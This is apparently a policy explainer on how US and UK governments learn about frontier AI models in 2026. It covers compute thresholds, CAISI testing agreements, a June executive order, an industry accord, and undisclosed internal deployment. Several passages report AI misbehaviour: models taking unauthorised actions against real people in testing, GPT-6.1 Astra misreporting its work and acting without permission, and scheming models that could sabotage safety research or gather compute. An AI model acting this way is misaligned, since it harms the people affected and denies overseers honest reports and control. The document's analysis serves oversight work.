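Developers also spend increasing amounts on running finished models, including for their own research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. According to Epoch's November figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training-compute thresholds exclude all of this use, even when the agents are helping to build the next model.

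The order covered even models that nobody planned to sell, because the duty to report began with training, not release. But it did not require companies to report how they used a model after training it. Officials would therefore have known that a model like Mythos Preview existed, who held its weights and how it did in tests, but not whether it was writing the company's code or designing its experiments.

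Follow-up questions could have filled several of these gaps for companies that were already reporting. An official could have asked how a company divided its computing between training, experiments and running models, which smaller models it had distilled from a reported one, and what work its unreleased models were doing. The company might have objected that some of this lay outside the order, but it would have had to say so, and the official would have learned something from the refusal. A company that never crossed a threshold would not have been asked any questions.

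### Was the threshold already out of date?

Critics of compute thresholds can rightly cite Grok 4 as evidence that compute is a poor measure of danger. It had the largest publicly known training run, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If the largest model isn't clearly the most capable, a rule based on size will lead officials to focus on the wrong models.

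Defenders of the threshold reply that it was meant to identify which companies to question, not to measure danger. Compute suits that purpose because a developer knows the figure before the model exists, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test. The figure is also harder to dispute than a phrase like "serious risk to security", and a university lab below the threshold doesn't have to prove that its model is harmless.

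The 10^26 trigger would probably have required xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to report in 2025. xAI crossed it twice. Anthropic said its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch puts at about a third of the threshold. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Because the rule covered plans, any of these companies would have had to report once it intended to start a training run above the threshold within six months, and officials could then have asked about its smaller models too.

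The reply is weaker for a company that never needs a training run that large. A model that can help a beginner make a pathogen is just as dangerous when better models exist, and each improvement in training methods lets more companies build one below the threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time.

The workload, however, is a reason to raise the threshold. Epoch projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators will have to raise a fixed threshold or deal with a great many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. The workload is lighter because companies file the reports, and there are far fewer companies than models. Still, no single number can keep up with better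 methods and also keep the number of reports small. Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace 10^26 with technical conditions of its own, but the department's 2024 proposal kept it.

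## What do developers now give governments by agreement?

Since President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the federal government has relied mostly on developers' consent to learn about new models. Five companies have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. A framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 invites developers to let officials examine models with strong hacking abilities before release. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to police themselves. The UK AISI also tests models only if developers agree.

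| Arrangement | Who decides what to share? | When? | What if a company declines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer, on terms it has negotiated | Before release, with further tests afterwards | No announced penalty |
| June 2026 framework | The developer offers a model; an intelligence agency decides whether it counts | Up to 30 days before selected partners get it | No penalty in the order, but officials have other ways to apply pressure |
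| The Accord | The company; nothing has to go to the government | No dates | No announced penalty |
| UK AISI | The developer, and lately the White House too | Usually before release | No penalty |

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Unlike the reporting rule, the agreements survived the change of president. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had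 put rapid innovation first.

NIST has published the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which helps because evaluators learn little about what a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them, and users sometimes get around refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings, so a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with facts she isn't allowed to tell the company.

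The 2023 order required developers to report the results of their own tests, whereas the voluntary arrangement lets CAISI run tests itself. The voluntary arrangement is better for judging whether a particular model is dangerous, but worse for most other purposes, because a tester who knows what a model can do may still not know how large the next training run will be or who can copy the weights.

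The 40 evaluations are also hard to interpret, because only the developers know how many serious models they built in that time. Testing 40 models would have covered most of the total if developers had built 50, but only a fifth if they had built 200. CAISI may also have tested fewer than 40 models, because some of the evaluations may have covered the same one twice.

NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for developers to hand over a model, no penalty for withholding one, and no power to stop a release after a bad result. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix.

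Meta was the most prominent American developer missing from the five in May. In late June, officials were still urging it to share its models, although by August it was taking part in talks on the separate White House framework. CAISI can test models with public weights without an agreement, because anyone can run them. CAISI had already examined a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found it weaker on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

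The government can also weaken the arrangement. In June 2026 the White House issued a directive curbing CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Even if a developer is willing to share everything, somebody in government needs the staff and permission to look at it.

### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. BGR, a lobbying firm, found one other notable change: the final order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials agencies must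 consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the shorter period the only substantive difference.

Under the White House order, agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold on it. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government early access, and the two can choose "trusted partners" who will use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure before its wider release.

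The 30 days count back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to those partners. If that date is 1 September, government access could begin on 2 August at the earliest. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gives officials access on 31 August still takes part. The abandoned reporting rule would have given much longer notice, but only of a planned training run, not of what the finished model could do.

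The developer has to start the process. The NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have, and a developer can't run a classified test on its own model unless officials share the test. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. A company that doesn't want to ask can therefore truthfully say it doesn't know whether it has a covered model.

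In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks says the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to incremental new versions. The order doesn't contain this limit. It refers to a threshold, and a slightly improved version of a model that is over the threshold will be over it too. If officials follow Sacks, a developer could improve a model greatly through small updates that the order wouldn't cover. Ten successive versions that each improve on the last by 10 per cent would make the final model about 2.6 times as good as the original, without any of them being a step-change.

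The designation also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. The tests under CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical risks as well.

The June order gives participating developers less protection than section 705 would, which sets prison terms for officials who leak. The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. Developers must rely on the terms they can negotiate or on other laws.

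### Can a company really say no?

The order's clause against mandatory licensing leaves a developer free to refuse access and release its model anyway. But officials keep their powers under other laws. That same month, they used one to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took the models off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again.

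The White House had already put pressure on Anthropic that spring. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations to help them find and patch flaws in their software. The White House opposed its plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone, including the government. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit the preview.

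OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. After what happened to Anthropic, it's hard to tell how much of this cooperation was voluntary, though both companies may have wanted to do it anyway.

This kind of pressure works best on a model that a company wants to sell, and much less well when the company has no plans to release the model or hasn't told officials that it exists.

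### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see the framework's details, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see them. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework.

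Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people familiar with the discussions. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), it reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that it didn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mix of administration officials would carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

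Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than versions from partway through training. This gives testers a more accurate picture of what customers will use. But testers then start work when the company has probably already planned its launch, and a serious problem found at that stage is expensive to fix.

The review would take place in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used the model, and the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. This limit could be the most demanding part of the framework, because a company that uses its newest model to write code would have to do without it or use it less for up to a month. That would give companies a reason to submit a model late, or not at all.

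The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can test those models without permission once they are public, but the framework would not give them access before release. That may matter soon after a closed model is released, because open models can reach similar capabilities within months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

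Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because developers could train models to do well or badly on tests they had seen. It's much less clear why the public shouldn't know which kinds of models developers are supposed to submit, or how long a review should last. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has ignored the framework, so a refusal does little damage to its reputation.

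### The Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Four of them also have CAISI agreements. Microsoft has one too but did not sign the Accord.

The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

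1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
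4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible way to run a company with dangerous products, and because it covers training, the controls should start before release. But the reports go only to the board. The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) give the government no right to review the controls and do not commit companies to publish what the auditors find. The signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but the public may never see the results.

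Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

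The Accord could still help officials indirectly. If the companies keep their promises, each will have a file of audit reports and board papers. The official in the earlier Larkspur example, who didn't know the model L5 existed, would know to ask for everything the auditor had sent to the board committee, and would probably find L5 in it. She would still need a legal basis to demand it.

### Britain's access

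UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. It has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so it relies on its relationships with developers, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Those relationships can give the institute very good access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an internet connection and with important cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the institute published a count of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

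Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had neither explained the decision nor linked it to the July findings. There may be no link, but any testing body that depends on consent knows that a developer that dislikes one set of results can skip the next test.

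Later that month, Kelly reported that Anthropic might skip the institute again, and that OpenAI might too. The explanation this time was the White House's request that US agencies test first, so British access now depends on the American government as well as on the companies.

Washington has some reason to make the request. Every extra group with access to a powerful hacking model adds to the risk of a leak, and a government will naturally want to protect its own networks first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they have the same flaws. If British testers have to wait, British officials may not learn how urgent those flaws are until the model is in use. Becoming a "trusted partner" under the June order might help Britain, but in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

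### Is voluntary access enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. Agencies finished the June framework within 60 days, while the 2023 order had produced only a survey and a proposed rule after almost 15 months. Officials can also change an agreement when the technology changes, without new rulemaking.

They also argue that companies are more candid when they cooperate by choice. The safeguard-free models that developers give to CAISI are good evidence for this. A company facing a legal demand will probably ask its lawyers for the narrowest answer that complies, and its engineers may be less willing to explain an unexpected result that nobody asked about.

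Semafor argued that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the real value of early access is a head start on new cyber capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway. Companies also need things from the government. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the things that no private company can replicate. If both sides gain from testing, companies have a reason to take part voluntarily.

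Critics doubt that the testers are independent enough. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government and works through voluntary agreements, which leaves its evaluations open to industry influence even if they are rigorous. Secrecy makes its independence harder to check. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that government reviews of drugs and vehicles use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The June order instead puts the most important decisions inside an intelligence agency. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the administration is also harder to trust with the job because it has gutted agencies and is open to outside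 influence.

The argument from candour is the strongest one for voluntary access, but it applies only to models that a company chooses to show. It also assumes that a legal duty would end cooperation. The evidence so far suggests that a light duty, at least, does not. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and three more developers signed agreements with CAISI in May. A government could require developers to report that a model exists and still rely on their goodwill for detailed testing. Several bills in Congress would go further and make access itself mandatory.

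Voluntary access also has drawbacks for the companies. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the August arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants more federal scrutiny of AI, worried that the administration might use testing to push companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. Both objected to the discretion officials have when nobody has written down what they may ask for. Under a published rule, Anthropic would have known what it had to show the government before it launched Mythos 5, and would have had grounds to object if officials wanted more.

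## Can a developer keep an unreleased model to itself?

No federal rule stops a company from training a frontier model, using it internally and never telling the federal government about it. The voluntary arrangements don't close this gap, because they mostly assume a planned release. The June 2026 framework counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer with no such plan has no date to count from. The published terms of CAISI's agreements also set no deadline for offering a model.

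Larkspur, the imaginary company that used its model L5 only in-house, could have joined both arrangements and still said nothing about L5.

### Where each arrangement begins

A model usually goes through five stages, though the stages overlap and some models never reach the last two.

| Stage | What happens | US arrangements that begin here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer produces the weights | The revoked 2023 order, which covered even planned runs; the Accord's internal controls, which report only to the company's board |
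| Internal testing | Staff and invited outsiders find out what the model can do | CAISI's agreements, if the developer offers the model |
| Internal use | The model does the company's own work | Nothing federal; California requires risk summaries from large developers |
| Limited release | Selected partners or customers get access | The June framework, up to 30 days beforehand |
| General release | Anyone can use the model | CAISI's follow-up tests, and tests by any outsider who cares to run them |

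Because the stages overlap, even a thorough review before release can miss earlier problems. Anthropic's staff started out using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, while most of the tests in the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks) used the final version. The card describes some bad behaviour by earlier versions. But officials reportedly want companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a reviewer who saw only such a model wouldn't learn how earlier versions had behaved on the company's own computers.

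### Why would a company keep its best model in-house?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) argued that developers would have growing reasons not to sell their most advanced systems.

A developer might keep a model to itself to do its own AI research. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that could do their job might take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access could look small by comparison. Rivals can also buy whatever a company sells, so if the first developer to build human-level AI takes most of the market, the leader has a reason to withhold both its model and any news of it.

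The labour argument explains why a company would use a model internally, but not why it would refuse to sell it too, since the same weights can serve both uses. A company would have reason to refuse if chips were so scarce that serving customers got in the way of research. The competition argument doesn't depend on such scarcity, but somebody still has to pay for the chips, which already cost Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview, lists Google and Microsoft as launch partners even though they build competing models, but its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. So far, companies seem to delay and restrict their best models more than they keep them entirely to themselves.

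Stix and colleagues describe two risks from models that developers use only internally. The first is that people lose control of a model. It might hide aims that its developers didn't intend, which the paper calls scheming. If the company then uses the model to automate its research, the model could sabotage safety work or gain more computing power for itself, and it would be hard to catch because it would be hiding its aims. The second risk is that automated research could speed up progress out of public view, leaving governments little time to prepare.

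The second risk comes from the people in charge. A company might limit access to its best model to a few people, or in the extreme case to the chief executive. Stix and colleagues worry that a company with such a model could gain so much power unnoticed that democratic institutions could no longer check it. This is the more speculative risk, since it requires a very large and lasting lead over everyone else. Closed models lead Chinese open ones by a few months on cyber tasks, which doesn't look like such a lead, but that comparison used released models, and outsiders can't measure a lead that a company keeps secret.

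The paper also suggested, while acknowledging that this was speculation, that safeguards might be weaker inside companies than outside, because they often make a model less useful and a company's reputation depends more on what its customers see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since described fairly extensive internal safeguards, including encryption of saved copies, monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work, and alignment tests that can block internal use. Before giving its staff Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems.

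These are real precautions, but the companies write the rules and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It also found some problems in its safety processes only after it had started using Mythos Preview internally. Stix and colleagues expected companies to find such problems this way.

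### What did Anthropic tell officials about Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. A leak revealed the model's existence on 26 March. NCT (2026), a small news site relaying an Axios story, reported that three days later Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The limited release followed on 7 April.

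Anthropic says that before that release it briefed senior officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, among those Anthropic briefed. The system card also lists "government organizations" among the model's outside testers, but does not name them.

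Some officials therefore knew about the model by 29 March, 33 days after Anthropic's staff started using it. They may have known much sooner, but the date of the first briefing isn't public. It is also unclear whether Anthropic told them how it was using the model internally.

More officials heard about the model after the limited release. Anthropic named no government agency among its launch partners, but Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing its own access. Agency technology chiefs attended briefings on 7 and 8 May, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee received one in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, after several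 weeks of work with its partners and the US government.

This is a good record for a voluntary system. Anthropic briefed officials even while it was fighting the government in court over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk.

### What about OpenAI's Astra models?

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing. On OpenAI's scale, a critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company slowed the model's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

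Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The statement doesn't show whether officials also received the test results or were told how OpenAI was using the model. It also concerns a planned release, and OpenAI would have had no delay to report if it had always meant to keep Astra in-house.

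OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new version was better at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

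It isn't publicly known whether officials had access to GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI cancelled its release. For a launch on 15 October, the framework would have allowed access from 15 September, so they may already have been testing it. If they weren't, the cancellation removed the date that would have given them access. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI still uses the model in its own work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

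### Are there stronger models that nobody has announced?

By late November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

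Anonymous employees can exaggerate, and the people most worried about a model may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But as Mills notes, some of the evidence is public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem over 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Officials can learn from a published proof that a strong model exists, but not whether it can also break into a bank's computers or who is allowed to run it.

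OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Neither company addressed what it tells the government. How much officials know about these particular models isn't public.

### How long do companies use models before releasing them?

Developers publish few dates for their internal use of models, and those dates don't all measure the same thing. The two oldest cases below come from Stix and colleagues. Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that imitates people's voices.

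| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Finished in late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Available to staff six months before release | March 2023 | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In use from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days, with no general release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In testing by 7 August 2026 | Selected organisations first, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
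| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | In testing by 28 September 2026 | Release cancelled | No end date |

The system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions an initial period of restricted internal use but gives no start date, so the real delay was probably longer than 27 days. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Some systems are never released. Meta used TestGen-LLM only on its own software, for Instagram and Facebook. That tool posed little threat, but a developer could keep a dangerous model internal in the same way.

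Five models are too few to show whether the delays are getting shorter, but they do show how much of a delay a 30-day window can miss. If the June framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had given officials the full 30 days, they could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff began using it. With GPT-4, officials would have missed about five of the six months.

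The four OpenAI models that set new highs on Epoch AI's capability index between December 2025 and April 2026 came about 44 days apart on average. At that pace, a company that uses a model for 42 days before showing it to anyone is about one model ahead of what the public can see.

### Don't developers have good reasons to tell?

Developers have reasons to brief officials, and the case of Mythos Preview illustrates several. The government is a large potential customer, and the White House wanted the model even while other officials were trying to blacklist its maker. A company also looks much better warning people before an attack than explaining itself afterwards. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes the co-founder, Jack Clark, as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff". Stix and colleagues suggest that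 governments could add to these incentives by offering developers energy and better security in exchange for information about internal models.

A developer has the most reason to tell the government about a model that is good at hacking and about to reach outsiders. Officials can act on the warning by patching their networks, and the company gets credit for giving it. The company has less reason to disclose a model that only speeds up its own research, because the government would have no product to buy and nothing to patch, and the disclosure would reveal how far ahead the company is.

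The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 give developers another reason to be cautious about disclosing unreleased models. The order told Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government hasn't published the order, but those words could also cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. Another developer might conclude that it can avoid such restrictions by not telling officials about a model.

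Developers can also argue, sometimes correctly, that keeping a model in-house is a precaution. The main danger of Mythos Preview was that criminals would use it to break into computers, and they can't use it without access. While it held back Voice Engine, OpenAI used the extra time for safety research.

The argument is much weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove those faults. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The faults may even do more damage there if employees let the model change code or run experiments.

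Caution may justify holding a model back from customers, but it doesn't justify hiding the model from the government. A developer can tell a few officials that a model exists, what it can do and what the company uses it for, without giving anyone access.

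## Can a developer keep its methods and its pace of research secret?

An official who has tested a model may still not know how the developer made it or how soon the next one will arrive. No federal rule requires a developer to report either. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed more about their pace than ever before, but they chose what to reveal, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the most detailed account.

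### What the secrets look like

Many algorithmic secrets are routine engineering choices. A developer decides what text to train a model on and in what proportions. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) counts working out how much computer code to include as "fairly boring work" that may still improve models. The developer also chooses which problems to set during reinforcement learning and how to score the answers, and its engineers look for ways to use chips more efficiently. These choices make up a training recipe, and a rival could copy parts of it without obtaining the model's weights.

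Testing a finished model reveals little about its developer's methods or pace of research. The tester asks questions and scores the answers, which don't show how many operations the training took. If a method makes the finished model run faster, she may notice the speed, but she probably won't notice a method that only reduces the computation needed for training.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier, needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model with its usual recipe. Its researchers then find a better mix of training data, and a second model gets the same scores on every test after 5 × 10^25 operations. CAISI tests both models and finds no difference.

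At the price per operation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the cost of Larkspur's run has fallen from about $150 million to $50 million. Larkspur can now train three such models for what one used to cost, or spend the original 1.5 × 10^26 operations on a single model that would have taken 4.5 × 10^26 under the old recipe, if the saving holds at that size. A competitor with a third as many chips could match Larkspur if it learned the recipe. At the historical rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months, the field would take about 13 months to make a gain this large.

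If the official knew how many operations each run took, she could calculate the threefold reduction without learning anything about the data mix. Under the 2023 order, she would have received the first figure but not necessarily the second, because the second run used fewer operations than the order's reporting threshold.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

Anthropic volunteered several figures about its pace in *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the real gain.

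Even an accurate figure for researchers' output wouldn't give the pace of research, because experiments also need chips. In a July note for METR (2026), a researcher guessed that staff would have to be about 3.5 times as productive before the overall pace doubled. A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses, gives almost the same answer. It makes progress in software proportional to

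(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If computing power stays fixed, 3.5 times the labour gives 3.5^0.55, or about 2.0, times the progress. The fourfold gain that staff reported gives about 2.1 times. So in March Anthropic had either slightly more than doubled its progress or fallen some way short of doubling it, depending on how much its staff had overestimated their gain. Anthropic thought at the time that the gain in progress was "well short of" two.

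METR could look much more closely at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks there, until 29 October, doing work equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR called its access "unprecedented" and said it included forecasts for a future model, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

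The public case for METR's estimate of a doubling rests mostly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR divided the index's rate of increase since October 2025 by its rate from March 2024 to October 2025 and got 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

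When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument very hard to sustain.

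METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra computing power causes much of the acceleration. In the formula above, doubling labour alone gives 1.5 times the progress, while doubling both labour and computing power gives twice the progress. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic treats its compute figures as commercially sensitive.

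### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but they can't read the analysis behind that finding. METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

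An estimate of algorithmic progress, such as the threefold saving at Larkspur, shows how large an improvement was but needn't reveal how anyone achieved it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Such an estimate might accelerate them by showing that a big saving is possible, though it would help them far less than the method itself.

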